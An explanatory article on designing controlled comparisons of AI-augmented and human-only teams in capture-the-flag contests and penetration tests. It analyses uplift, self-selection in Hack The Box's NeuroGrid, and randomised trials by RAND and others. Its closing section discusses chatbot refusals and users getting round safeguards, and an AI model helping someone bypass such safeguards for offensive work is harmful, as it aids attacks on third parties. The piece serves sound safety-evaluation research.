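# How to design controlled comparisons of AI-augmented and human-only teams on offensive security tasks

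## What is being compared, and what does "uplift" mean?

Offensive security is the practice of attacking computer systems, with their owners' permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Its two main settings are capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), which are timed competitions on specially prepared systems, and penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on real or realistic systems. Researchers now use both to evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) by letting some teams use an AI system, withholding it from others, and comparing the results. A difference in results is easy to compute but harder to attribute to the AI, because the teams may also have differed in skill, equipment or the problems they faced.

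### Contests and penetration tests

*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) traces CTFs to the hacker conference DEF CON in the mid-1990s. Most contests today follow the "Jeopardy" format, in which every team receives the same set of independent challenges. In the attack-defence format, teams protect their own network services while attacking their rivals'. Jeopardy suits a controlled comparison better because one team's solves do not depend on how well another team defends.

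A challenge consists of a short description and some material to work on, such as a program, a file or the address of a website. Its author has hidden a flag in it, a string of text that serves as proof of a solution. One of the simplest challenges, "Mod 26" from the school contest picoCTF, gives the player a line of gibberish that begins "cvpbPGS". According to a solution on CTFtime, a website about such contests, the player decodes the line by moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that c becomes p, v becomes i, and the seven letters turn into "picoCTF", the opening of the flag. The player submits the decoded line, and the team gets its points if the contest software finds that it matches the stored flag. No judge has to assess the work, which is much of the attraction for researchers. Hacking the challenges is also legal because, as picoCTF explains to newcomers, the organisers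 set them up to be hacked.

"Mod 26" is a cryptography challenge; harder ones involve flawed uses of real ciphers. In web challenges, the player looks for a vulnerability in a site, such as a login form that passes a visitor's text to the database as a command. Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. In binary exploitation ("pwn" in contest slang), the player corrupts a similar program's memory or abuses its logic until it yields protected data or control of the machine. Florida Atlantic University's *CTF Categories*, a guide for beginners, ranks binary exploitation as the most technically demanding category. Forensics means reconstructing events from files, memory dumps or recorded network traffic.

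Points reflect how difficult the organisers expect a challenge to be. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-hour university contest in which an easy challenge earned 300 points, a medium one 500 and a hard one 1,000, with 7,700 points available over 17 challenges. These difficulty labels are comparable only within one contest. Tang and colleagues place picoCTF at the easy end, the university contest CSAW in the middle and DEF CON's own contest at the hard end, so a "hard" challenge for schoolchildren may be easy for professionals.

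In a penetration test, a client permits testers to attack a system within agreed limits, and the testers deliver a list of the vulnerabilities they found. The work runs through phases, including reconnaissance (learning what the system consists of), exploitation (using a weakness to get in) and privilege escalation (turning a limited account into a powerful one). *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) uses these phases to map where language models can assist. A penetration test has no flag by default, and testers, unlike contest players, do not know whether there is anything to find or how many weaknesses there are, so somebody has to check what they report. Some studies use an attack chain, a sequence of dependent steps that make up a complete intrusion. The steps follow the order of a penetration test, but the answers are prepared in advance, as in a contest.

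### Four possible arms

An arm is one of the groups in a comparison. For offensive security there are four obvious ones:

- **People alone.** A human-only team may use ordinary security tools but no generative AI.
- **People with a chatbot.** Team members ask questions and paste in output, but they run the commands and decide what to try.
- **People supervising agents.** The AI plans and executes work on the target, while people set its goals, correct it or take over.
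- **Agents alone.** An autonomous agent plans, runs commands and submits flags with no human help on the content, though somebody still has to switch it on.

The teams in the two middle arms are AI-augmented. An agent also needs a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions. The harness is part of what a study tests. Tang and colleagues ran four harnesses with three models each on their contest's challenges, and the stronger models' scores varied sharply between harnesses. Describing an arm only as "teams with AI" therefore leaves out a factor that can affect the results.

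Four arms make six pairs, and the gap within each pair answers its own question.

| Arms compared | Question that the gap answers |
|---|---|
| People alone / people with a chatbot | How much does advice from a model add to a team's own skill? |
| People alone / people supervising agents | How much does a team gain when it can delegate the work itself? |
| People with a chatbot / people supervising agents | What changes when the AI acts as well as advises? |
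| People alone / agents alone | Could the AI do the team's job? |
| People with a chatbot / agents alone | Does a person in the middle help the AI or hold it up? |
| People supervising agents / agents alone | What do the people still contribute? |

What the first pair measures depends on who the people are. With novices, it shows whether a chatbot lets someone carry out an attack they otherwise could not. With professionals, who could do the work anyway, it measures productivity, such as whether they test more systems or test the same systems in fewer hours. The last pair addresses whether AI could replace people. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the difference between human-plus-AI and AI alone the "cyborg gap" and proposes tracking it to learn when and in which fields people stop adding anything.

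A result from comparing one pair of conditions does not carry over to another pair. In the contest that Tang and colleagues studied, the best agent scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. That is evidence about whether AI can replace a team. The study's participants had a chatbot, but measuring how much it helped them would require similar people to attempt the same challenges without it. Studies can cover several questions at once by running more arms. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), from a neighbouring field, compared novices without AI, novices with it, models alone and human experts. The experts provide a benchmark, since a novice who doubles a very low score may still be far from competent.

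### Uplift is a difference between two outcomes, and only one of them happens

Uplift is the change in performance caused by access to AI, for given people, tasks and limits. Take one team, one set of challenges and one weekend. Call the share of challenges it would solve with AI Y(1), and the share it would solve without AI Y(0). The team's uplift is

Y(1) − Y(0).

The definition refers to access, so a team that has the AI but barely uses it still counts as a team with AI, and its low use is part of the measured effect. The effect among teams that do use the AI is a different quantity, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to report the two separately.

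The same guidelines prefer "treatment effect" to "uplift" as a main label because "uplift" presupposes an improvement. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 researchers who have experience of such studies, keeps the word but concedes that it is a misnomer, because some studies have found no gain in performance. The objection is fair, since a chatbot that makes a team waste three hours on a false lead lowers the team's score, and the formula then gives a negative number.

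Nobody can observe both halves of the formula, because the team either had the AI that weekend or did not. Berrevoets and Verbeke (2019), in *Causal Simulations for Uplift Modeling*, cite the statistician Paul Holland's name for this, the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Running the team twice does not solve the problem, because the members already know the solutions on the second attempt. Even with fresh challenges, they have had practice, and the new set may be easier or harder than the old one. Researchers can instead estimate an average effect by subtracting the mean result of a group without AI from the mean result of a group with it. The group without AI stands in for what the other group would have done without it, which works only if the two groups are alike in everything except the AI.

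A hypothetical example shows how much the result depends on that condition. Suppose that strong teams solve 60% of the challenges without AI and 70% with it, while weak teams solve 20% without it and 30% with it. The uplift is 10 percentage points for both groups. Suppose also that teams choose their side, and that 80% of the teams on the AI side are strong but only 20% on the human-only side. The AI side then averages 62% and the human-only side 28%. Of the 34-point gap, 24 points come from the difference in team strength. If strong teams prefer to compete without AI, in the same proportions, the AI side averages 38% and the human-only side 52%. AI would then appear to lower the solve rate by 14 points, although it raises the rate for both strong and weak teams by 10.

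A comparison is confounded when something other than the AI differs between the groups and also affects the outcome. This can happen in real contests. In the main 2025 contest that Xi and colleagues analysed, teams chose how to work with AI. The 17 teams that steered a model by conversation solved an average of 2.7 challenges, the two that used autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and the three that combined both methods averaged 7.7. Xi and colleagues caution that the last two groups are tiny and that the teams may have differed in experience and engineering effort. People who can build a working agent in ten days probably knew more to begin with. Results from contests that invite agents to compete, such as Hack The Box's NeuroGrid, need the same scrutiny of who entered.

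The standard remedy is random assignment. The researcher recruits one pool of participants and decides by chance who gets the AI, as RAND, a research institute, did in its trial of offensive cyber tasks. A coin toss, for instance, is unrelated to skill, ambition or free time, so on average it balances these between the groups, along with traits that nobody thought to measure. Luck can still easily put the best three of ten teams in the same group, but a comparably lopsided split is much less likely with hundreds of teams.

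Randomisation equalises the groups only at the start. If the AI group then also gets a training course, the difference in results reflects both the AI and the course, and later analysis cannot separate their effects. The "without AI" condition needs the same care. One of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so a control group always has some technology and uplift is always relative to it. The same AI will usually look less useful when the human-only team has a search engine and a good library of past solutions than when it has only a bare laptop.

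Even when teams are split fairly, the result can be uninformative if the challenges are too hard or too easy for them. A floor effect occurs when almost nobody in either arm solves a challenge, and a ceiling effect when almost everybody does. Both push the measured gap towards zero, however much the AI helps. The contest of Xi and colleagues had challenges near both extremes. Three of the five binary-exploitation challenges were not solved by any of the 22 teams, while 18 teams solved the easiest cryptography challenge. Which challenges are too hard or too easy also changes as models improve. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) returned to attack chains that nearly all human participants had failed to solve, with or without a chatbot, and found that newer agents solved every one in under an hour.

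The gap between the two groups' solve rates can be expressed as an absolute difference or as a ratio. If human-only teams solve 10% of the challenges and AI-augmented teams solve 30%, the difference is 20 percentage points and the ratio is three. A rise from 1% to 3% is also threefold, but it amounts to only two extra solves per hundred attempts, and at such low rates a few lucky solves can double or halve the ratio. A rise from 60% to 80% is again 20 points, but only a third more solves. Since neither figure can be calculated from the other, reporting both solve rates lets readers work out the difference and the ratio.

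### What the answer is for

Developers of the most capable models have promised to tie their safeguards to risk thresholds, some of which depend on how much a model would help an attacker. A study meant to test such a threshold should use whole intrusions as tasks and recruit participants who resemble the people a regulator worries about, who are often novices or moderately skilled. Researchers can't recruit actual criminals. Paskov and colleagues describe students and professionals as the usual substitutes, though their motives and constraints differ from those of criminals. One of their interviewees warns that a study that finds no uplift along one route of attack has not ruled out uplift along others. A safety decision may also depend on what people will manage after two years of practice with a model, which a trial with first-time users does not measure.

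When the purpose is training, the participants are students and the tasks must be at the limit of their ability. Contests are a common teaching tool, and *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) examines how close AI assistance can bring a novice to the results of participants in a national contest. A higher score with AI doesn't prove that a student has learned, because the student may have copied commands without understanding them. A teacher therefore also needs to test students later, on new challenges and without AI.

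A manager deciding how many testers to employ needs a study of working professionals doing realistic penetration tests, including the hours they spend weeding out false findings and writing the report. It would be useful to compare professionals using their present tools with similar professionals supervising agents, and then to compare supervised agents with agents working alone. The manager would learn very little from a study of beginners solving contest puzzles, even if it were well randomised.

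## How should teams be registered and assigned to the two sides?

In November 2025, Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking contests and sells cybersecurity training, compared human-only teams with teams that used AI in a contest called NeuroGrid. By the company's calculation, the AI side solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only side. The AI's contribution to that gap depends on who signed up for each side. This section uses NeuroGrid to explain what can go wrong at registration, then uses two other kinds of contest to explain what an organiser gains or loses by registering teams differently.

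### How NeuroGrid was set up

According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a briefing for security executives, 1,337 human-only teams and 156 AI-agent teams registered. Of these, 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-agent teams attempted at least one challenge. Both sides had 72 hours, from 20 to 23 November, for the same 36 challenges, which covered nine domains (including web, cryptography, forensics and blockchain) at four difficulty levels.

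The AI teams connected to the contest through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an AI application to use outside software. According to Hack The Box, an AI tool connected this way can read challenge details, start and stop the target machines, look up live scores and submit flags. An agent can therefore read a challenge and claim the points without anyone copying text back and forth. People supervised the agents, but the company's accounts differ on how consistently. Hack The Box describes human oversight as a feature of the AI side in its briefing, but wrote in its press release that AI-augmented teams "often" had it.

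Two participants' write-ups, both titled *Neurogrid CTF*, describe separately named events, one for humans only and one for AI only. A player who entered "Neurogrid CTF: Human-Only 2025" alone as "Legendary Queue" reports finishing in the top four. 0ca, who ran an agent called BoxPwnr, reports finishing fifth in the AI-only event and mentions a separate human-only version. The write-ups at least partly support the company's statement that both sides faced the same challenges, because they list the same four challenges in the AI category with the same difficulty labels.

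It is harder to tell whether the two events had the same conditions. 0ca reports that the top three AI teams stood to win $50,000 in AI credits. The briefing lists no prizes and no maximum team size for either event, so its readers cannot check whether these were equal. Accounts of the duration also differ slightly. The solo player calls the human-only event a four-day contest, which fits a 72-hour window spanning four calendar dates. But 0ca's dates for the AI event run to 24 November, a day later than the company's.

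Hack The Box held the challenges, the platform and the stated time limit constant in NeuroGrid, which many comparisons do not. But its briefing describes no procedure for assigning teams, and the write-ups are by people who entered one event or the other with their own tools. The press release calls NeuroGrid both the largest "controlled comparison" of its kind and a "side-by-side benchmark", and the second description is more accurate. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) repeats the word "controlled", describing what may be the largest "controlled dataset" on the subject.

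NeuroGrid's competitors chose their approach when they registered. Even so, in August 2026 Hack The Box again called NeuroGrid a controlled benchmark and contrasted it with a newer event in which competitors were free to choose theirs.

### Which way self-selection could push the gap

A team that enters an AI-only contest has to connect an agent to the platform. 0ca already had a working agent that supported Hack The Box contests and adapted it to MCP for this one. Like the agent builders in the contest Xi and colleagues analysed, people who can connect an agent probably knew more to begin with, which would widen the gap in the AI side's favour even if the agents contributed nothing.

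The effect may be the opposite among the best players. *ritsec 2026*, a blog post by a contest organiser, describes a widespread feeling among players that relying on language models ruins the fun for people who compete to challenge themselves and learn. If strong players who felt this way chose the human-only event, they would have raised its results and narrowed the gap, especially near the top of the rankings.

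An open contest also attracts casual entrants, who look at a challenge or two and leave. Of the 958 human-only teams that attempted something in NeuroGrid, 517 solved nothing, compared with 33 of the 120 AI-agent teams. Some of the 517 must have tried hard and failed, and the counts don't separate them from the casual entrants. But anyone can join a human-only contest with little effort, while building or configuring an agent takes enough work to deter casual entrants. A larger share of them on the human-only side would lower its average and make the AI look more useful than it is.

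*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that preparation varied widely among the AI teams at an earlier contest. One team had spent about 500 hours of developer time on its agent and another 17 hours, and both solved 19 of 20 challenges. If NeuroGrid's AI teams had put in weeks of unrecorded work, the gap would overstate what a team gains from being given an AI tool. Human players also arrive prepared, and some of the fastest at the earlier contest credited their speed to years of competitive play.

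Limited budgets can have the opposite effect. 0ca began NeuroGrid with a free model on six machines, moved to paid models cautiously, and turned to the coding agent Codex only on the last day, when it solved four more challenges, two of them hard. A larger budget might have raised the AI side's results. When participants pay for their own models, a contest therefore measures how well AI performs on the budgets they can afford.

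The effect of team size depends on which side had the larger teams. More people can work on more challenges at once, so large human-only teams would narrow the gap, and a human-only field of mostly solo players would widen it. The published counts don't show which side had larger teams. The solo entrant refers to 1,337 "players", which is exactly the company's figure for registered human-only teams, and both labels can be right only if each of those teams had one member.

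Other contests suggest that small teams are common and sometimes very good. Cyber Apocalypse, Hack The Box's annual contest, drew 18,369 players in 8,129 teams in March 2025, according to Petrov and Volkov. That is an average of 2.3 players per team, when the limit was 20. A member of a nine-person team wrote in *HackTheBox Cyber Apocalypse 2025* that its size had put it at a disadvantage, although it came 115th. Headcount also leaves out much of an AI team's capacity, since 0ca was one person with six machines working in parallel.

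Prizes affect both who enters and how hard they try. A prize paid in AI credits is worth most to people who already build agents. If the human-only event offers less, the AI teams also have more reason to work long hours. Both effects widen the performance gap between the two sides. Generous prizes on the human-only side could narrow it by attracting stronger players, and also by tempting teams to use AI secretly.

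Equal prize pools would not have made the incentives equal either. With three prizes on each side, a randomly chosen AI-agent team would have had a 3 in 156 chance of winning one, nearly nine times the 3 in 1,337 chance of a human-only team.

Teams may also enter a public contest for the publicity a strong agent would bring them. This can hide failures, because those who expect a poor result can choose not to enter. The agents that compete may therefore be better than the ones people typically have.

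Nobody can calculate the combined size of these effects, because Hack The Box has not published the teams' experience, size or preparation. Across the whole field, casual human entrants and skilled agent builders probably made the gap larger than AI alone would have. Among the top teams, the gap could overstate or understate the effect of AI, because the human-only side included experts who may have preferred to play without it.

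The organiser also has a commercial interest in how people read the result. The briefing recommends that companies invest in AI-assisted training and in staff who can direct agents. Help Net Security's *Hack The Box helps enterprises evaluate AI agents for cybersecurity roles* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the organiser introduced a service for evaluating companies' own agents and a system for scoring how well professionals supervise AI. Its reading of NeuroGrid, that AI is most useful under trained human direction, helps promote both products. This is a good reason to ask for the team-level data, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

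### One contest for people and agents

Hack The Box had tried a different design eight months before NeuroGrid, in which autonomous agents and human teams competed in one contest for one prize pool of $7,500. It ran the event, "AI vs Human", with Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, from 14 to 16 March 2025, though it is often dated to April, when Hack The Box published its account. Competitors had 48 hours to solve 20 cryptography and reverse engineering challenges, which CTFtime lists as very easy to medium in difficulty.

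Published counts of the teams disagree. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that eight AI teams competed against 403 human teams, and that five of the eight solved 19 challenges. Petrov and Volkov, who organised the event for Palisade, give 403 as the total for all registered teams. They count six AI teams with seven agents, because Palisade entered two agents, and report that four of the seven agents solved 19 challenges. Their count is easier to trust because they name every agent and give its score and rank. They also released the event's performance data.

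A shared contest removes some of NeuroGrid's uncertainties, since everyone competes for the same prizes over the same 48 hours, but the entrants still differ. Petrov and Volkov invited nine start-ups, three research groups and two leading AI laboratories to enter agents. None of the start-ups accepted, and only two teams entered by invitation. The other outside entrants volunteered. One was the team behind CAI, the agent with 500 hours of development, which finished first among the AI teams and 20th overall. *CAI* (2025), a paper about the agent, reports that it was active for only three hours of the contest.

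The organisers also fitted the contest to the agents. They chose challenges that an agent could solve on its own computer, without connecting to a remote machine, and set the difficulty so that one of Palisade's existing agents would solve about half. These choices suited their purpose of elicitation, which means trying to get the best possible performance out of an AI system. Attracting enthusiasts and giving them a fair chance to show what they can do helps answer a question such as "how high can today's best agent finish?", but the results of seven agents working without human help don't measure how much AI adds to a team.

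A week later, two of the AI teams entered Cyber Apocalypse with four agents. The best, CAI, solved 20 of 62 challenges and ranked 859th. Palisade's version of the coding agent Claude Code solved five, after solving 19 of 20 challenges the week before. Petrov and Volkov attribute the poor results of Palisade's agents to a harness that was not designed to work with external machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. These results therefore reflect how the agents were connected to the contest more than the model's skill at hacking.

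### Contests with mixed teams

In a third design, people and agents play on the same team. Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, an annual contest for company teams, used this design in May 2026. Hack The Box's *The biggest global CTF for business teams* describes a five-day event with more than 40 challenges, teams of one to 30 players, and prizes worth up to $38,000 in services. The event's "Hybrid Mode" allowed AI as a co-pilot, for instance to summarise logs or write a script, but fully or semi-autonomous solving was out of scope. Teams shortlisted for a prize could be asked to explain their solutions in an interview.

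After the event, Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reported 93 agent accounts on 54 teams. These accounts made up 2.7% of all registered accounts and earned 4.6% of the points. Agents appeared on 17 of the top 25 teams (68%) and 33 of the top 100, which leaves 16 of the 75 teams ranked 26th to 100th (21%). Teams with agents were therefore about three times as common in the top 25 as in the next 75.

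The company warns that the association does not prove that agents caused teams to rank high. A firm that can field 30 people is more likely both to rank high and to employ somebody who can set up an agent. Only 46 of the 93 accounts were active, so some of the 17 teams may have had an agent that never did anything. Conversely, an employee who used a chatbot and submitted the flag from a personal account would not appear in the agent count. Comparing the 54 teams with the rest would therefore mix up team size, resources and actual use of AI.

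Hack The Box applies this caution to the 2026 benchmark but not to NeuroGrid, which its brief presents as a more direct test. NeuroGrid did separate the two conditions more clearly, but both events share the problem of who chose which condition.

Their results are also easy to confuse. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) opens with the 2026 benchmark, but its headline refers to NeuroGrid, where the best human team solved 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. In the 2026 benchmark, 15 teams solved every challenge.

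### What a platform setting can enforce

Organisers who use Hack The Box's contest platform decide for each event how AI tools may connect to it. Hack The Box's *MCP Server options for admins* describes three options:

| Setting | Rule for participants | Comparison it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled (the default) | AI use is not permitted | The human-only arm |
| Enabled | AI use is optional | An arm that has access to AI and may use it or not |
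| MCP Only | Only participants who use MCP can join and compete | An arm in which every team has connected an AI tool |

The choice between "Enabled" and "MCP Only" changes what the study measures. "Enabled" suits measuring uplift, the effect of having access to AI, because teams that ignore the AI stay in the arm. Under "MCP Only", a team that cannot connect its tool, or decides not to use it, drops out of the contest. The remaining teams are those for which the technology worked, so their average will probably overstate how well it works.

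The "Disabled" setting closes the platform's own connection to AI tools and makes the rule clear to teams. It cannot stop a player from pasting a challenge into a chatbot in another window, and Hack The Box acknowledges in the same announcement that some players already use AI models. The setting is therefore best used to define an arm of the comparison, with separate evidence collected on whether teams in that arm followed the rule.

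Other contests define human-only teams by self-declaration or by a ban on AI. KalmarCTF, as described in *ritsec 2026*, let teams declare that they made little use of language models and listed them on a "humans only" scoreboard. The scoreboard carried no prizes, so teams had little to gain from a false declaration. However, teams still chose their own side, so the design has the same selection problem as NeuroGrid. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans all generative AI, including autocomplete in a code editor. This clearly defines a human-only team, but the contest has no AI-augmented teams for comparison.

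### Rules for registration

Teams should register before anyone knows which side they will be on. The organiser opens a single registration, explains both conditions, and accepts only teams willing to compete under either. Each team also states which side it would prefer. After registration closes, the organiser assigns the sides, ideally by lot. If teams must be allowed to choose, they should also do so after registration closes. The organiser will then still have the same information about every team and can see which teams withdraw after the choice. On a platform like Hack The Box's, where the AI setting applies to a whole event, the organiser can create two events with identical challenges and open them at the same time.

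The registration form should ask for the things that could explain a gap between the sides:

| What to record | What it helps to check |
|---|---|
| Number of people, and the hours each expects to play | Whether one side simply had more labour |
| Past contest results and years of security work | Whether one side was stronger to begin with |
| Experience with AI tools and agents | Whether the AI teams were unusually practised users |
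| Preferred side | Whether enthusiasts for AI differ from everyone else |
| Models, harness, number of parallel agents and budget | What "with AI" meant for each team |
| Hours spent preparing the setup | How much of the result came from engineering before the start |

The last two rows apply only to teams that use AI. The organiser should update them when the contest ends, because teams change tools during it, as 0ca did four times.

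If teams choose their side, these records allow a fairer comparison than the raw averages. In the earlier hypothetical example, an organiser who had recorded team strength could compare strong teams with strong teams and weak with weak, and would find the true uplift of 10 points instead of the raw 34. This works because strength is the only other difference between the sides in that example. In a real contest, ambition and free time also matter, and they are hard to measure with a form.

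Both sides should compete for prizes of the same kind and value, with the same chance of winning. This is simple when the sides are equal in size. Where one side is much larger, the organiser can scale the number of prizes to the number of teams, or pay every team a fixed amount for each solve. Cash is safer than AI credits, which are worth more to one side. Prizes also give teams a reason to cheat, so it makes sense to require winners to explain their solutions, as the 2026 benchmark could.

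Every team should test its setup before the contest starts. A short rehearsal is enough, in which the team connects to the platform, starts a remote target, attacks it with the tools it plans to use in the contest, and submits a practice flag. Such a rehearsal would have exposed the weakness of Palisade's harness before Cyber Apocalypse. Human-only teams should rehearse as well, because their tools can also fail and because otherwise only the AI side gets practice on the platform. The organiser should offer both sides the same technical help and keep a log of it.

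Finally, the organiser should report, for each side, how many teams registered, passed the rehearsal, attempted a challenge, solved one and stayed to the end, and why the others left. In NeuroGrid, 379 human-only teams (28%) and 36 AI-agent teams (23%) registered but never attempted a challenge. If some of those 36 gave up because they could not get an agent to work, leaving them out hides one of the drawbacks of using AI.

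The results depend on which teams are counted. Among teams that made an attempt, 72.5% of the AI side and 46% of the human-only side solved at least one challenge, a gap of 26.5 points. Among all registered teams, the shares were 56% and 33%, a gap of 23 points. In the AI vs Human event, the best agent placed 20th, which was in the top 5% of registered teams but only the top 13% of teams that solved at least one challenge.

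## What does a randomised trial add, and what has one found?

Random assignment balances differences between teams that registration forms don't record. It also lets researchers calculate how large a gap in results chance alone could have produced. In a contest like NeuroGrid, where teams chose for themselves whether to use AI, no such calculation can separate the effect of AI from the effect of which teams chose it.

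RAND ran a randomised trial of offensive cyber tasks for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. A paper on a biology trial of nearly the same size came out three months earlier, and it describes that trial's precautions against bias in enough detail for contest organisers to copy them.

### One learner against past entrants

Without random assignment, a study can produce figures that look like uplift. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* followed one undergraduate, who was also one of the paper's two authors. She had about six years of experience running computer systems but none in CTFs. She used CAI, the agent that had finished first among the AI teams in AI vs Human, on five reconstructed challenges from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge. The paper compares her results with those of 29 people who had tried that year's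 challenges and answered a survey advertised on the contest's Discord channel.

She solved four of the five challenges. The one labelled "hard" took her four hours, compared with an average of 7.7 hours among the few respondents who gave a time. A beginner's challenge took her seven hours, compared with their average of 1.8, partly because CAI could not operate a debugging tool properly and she had to do a calculation by hand. She failed the cryptography challenge after 20 attempts and ten hours. Only one of the four respondents who had tried it solved it.

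These figures don't measure uplift, because nobody knows how she would have done without CAI. Her years of systems work may explain much of her success, and she had already practised with CAI on another contest's challenges. The respondents volunteered for the survey and reported their own times. They aren't a human-only group either, because only 31% said they had no experience of using AI in their work. The authors rightly decline to run significance tests, because one person is neither a sample nor an average.

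Even a single learner could take part in a randomised comparison by tossing a coin before each challenge to decide whether to use the AI. She would need many more than five challenges, and skills she picked up with the AI could carry over to the challenges she attempted without it. As it stands, the study is more useful as a description of how AI helps a beginner. The student reported that CAI mainly gave her an overview and a place to start, and RAND found a similar pattern in its much larger trial.

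### The RAND trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in which 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. AISI wanted to know how much AI helps attackers who are not experts, so the trial covered two skill tiers, novices and "technical" participants. Some of the technical participants had a background in cybersecurity. RAND gave half of the participants access to AI and put the other half in control groups without it.

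The tasks formed three attack chains and involved network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Each chain was a series of questions, so RAND could measure how far participants got as well as whether they finished. According to Sperisen and colleagues, participants had eight hours and used the AI as a chatbot. The trial therefore compared people with and without a chatbot, and did not test agents. The AI arm used five models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its results are an average over the five, so the best model may have helped more than they suggest.

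| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the easiest chain, with AI minus without | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge, with AI relative to without | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Completion of the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

Aguirre and colleagues describe the estimates for completing whole chains as generally not statistically significant, and the differences in speed were not significant either. The harder chains provide little information about uplift because of the floor effect, so the evidence on whole intrusions comes mostly from the easiest chain.

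Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and attribute it to some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would raise performance on every step. If they are right, a chatbot in 2025 helped beginners start an attack more than it helped them finish one. This still matters for security because people who would have given up may persist long enough to succeed against an easy target.

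### Why "not significant" is not "no effect"

A significance test calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the AI made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant if this would happen less than 5% of the time. In a small trial, a real benefit can easily fail to reach significance.

Suppose a trial has 40 novices in each arm, and 8 finish a chain without AI and 15 finish it with AI. The gap is 17.5 percentage points, close to the one RAND found for novices. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −2 to +37 points. That range includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, but it also includes an effect that would nearly triple the completion rate. The trial therefore would not justify reporting that "AI gave no uplift".

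The difference between RAND's two tiers is even harder to estimate, because it combines the chance errors of four groups. With 40 technical participants in each arm as well, the margin of error on a 13-point difference would be nearly 30 points either way. Technical participants may also have finished the easiest chain so often without AI that they had less room to improve. Aguirre and colleagues rightly call their evidence of higher uplift among novices "limited".

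*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on the production of a virus. Everyone had the internet, and 77 people also had AI models. Four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was therefore 0.79 times the rate without it. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and also with AI multiplying it by 2.6.

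Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The tasks proved much harder than they expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and they acknowledge that it was too small for the success rates they observed. Their conclusion that AI "did not substantially increase" completion is therefore stronger than the main result alone can support.

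Such a trial can support a claim that a model is safe only if the upper end of the interval lies below the smallest increase that would cause concern. Organisers should decide what that increase is before they see the data.

### Times of the people who finished

Another weakness of RAND's speed figures is that they include only people who completed a challenge. The AI can affect who finishes, so the finishers in the two arms may differ despite randomisation.

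In the illustration above, the eight people who finish without AI may be the fastest in their arm. If AI helps seven slower people finish just before the deadline, the average time of finishers with AI rises, even though AI slowed nobody down. Conversely, if false leads from the AI make slower people miss the deadline, the remaining finishers look faster than the arm as a whole. RAND's ratios of 2.2 and 1.4 could therefore understate or overstate the time AI saves.

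Any other selection after random assignment raises the same problem. In the biology trial's cell culture task, 68.8% of everyone assigned to AI succeeded, against 55.3% of the control arm, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. Both arms had 64 such people, so AI had no obvious effect on how many stayed, but it could have affected which people stayed. Comparing everyone assigned is therefore safer. Hong and colleagues also kept everyone in their analysis of speed by counting people who never succeeded as unfinished when the trial ended. In that analysis, the AI arm completed cell culture about six days earlier.

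### Refusals

Half of the participants with AI in the RAND trial had a model refuse to answer them. Of those, 40% (about 16 people, or a fifth of the AI arm) needed three or more follow-up messages. Aguirre and colleagues conclude that the refusals made participants less efficient.

The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. This is the right choice for studying what members of the public can do with a commercial chatbot, but it probably underestimates what the same model could do for someone who gets round the safeguards, or for a professional tester whose supplier has lifted them. Hong and colleagues instead used models without safety classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous requests. A comparison of the two trials would need to allow for the difference in safeguards as well as the difference in subject.

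To measure how much refusals hinder participants, a trial needs a third arm that uses the same model with the safeguards removed, under suitable security, and it must assign participants to that arm at random. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who didn't would not measure this effect, because participants who got further into an attack may have asked for more dangerous things, in which case refusals would be correlated with success.

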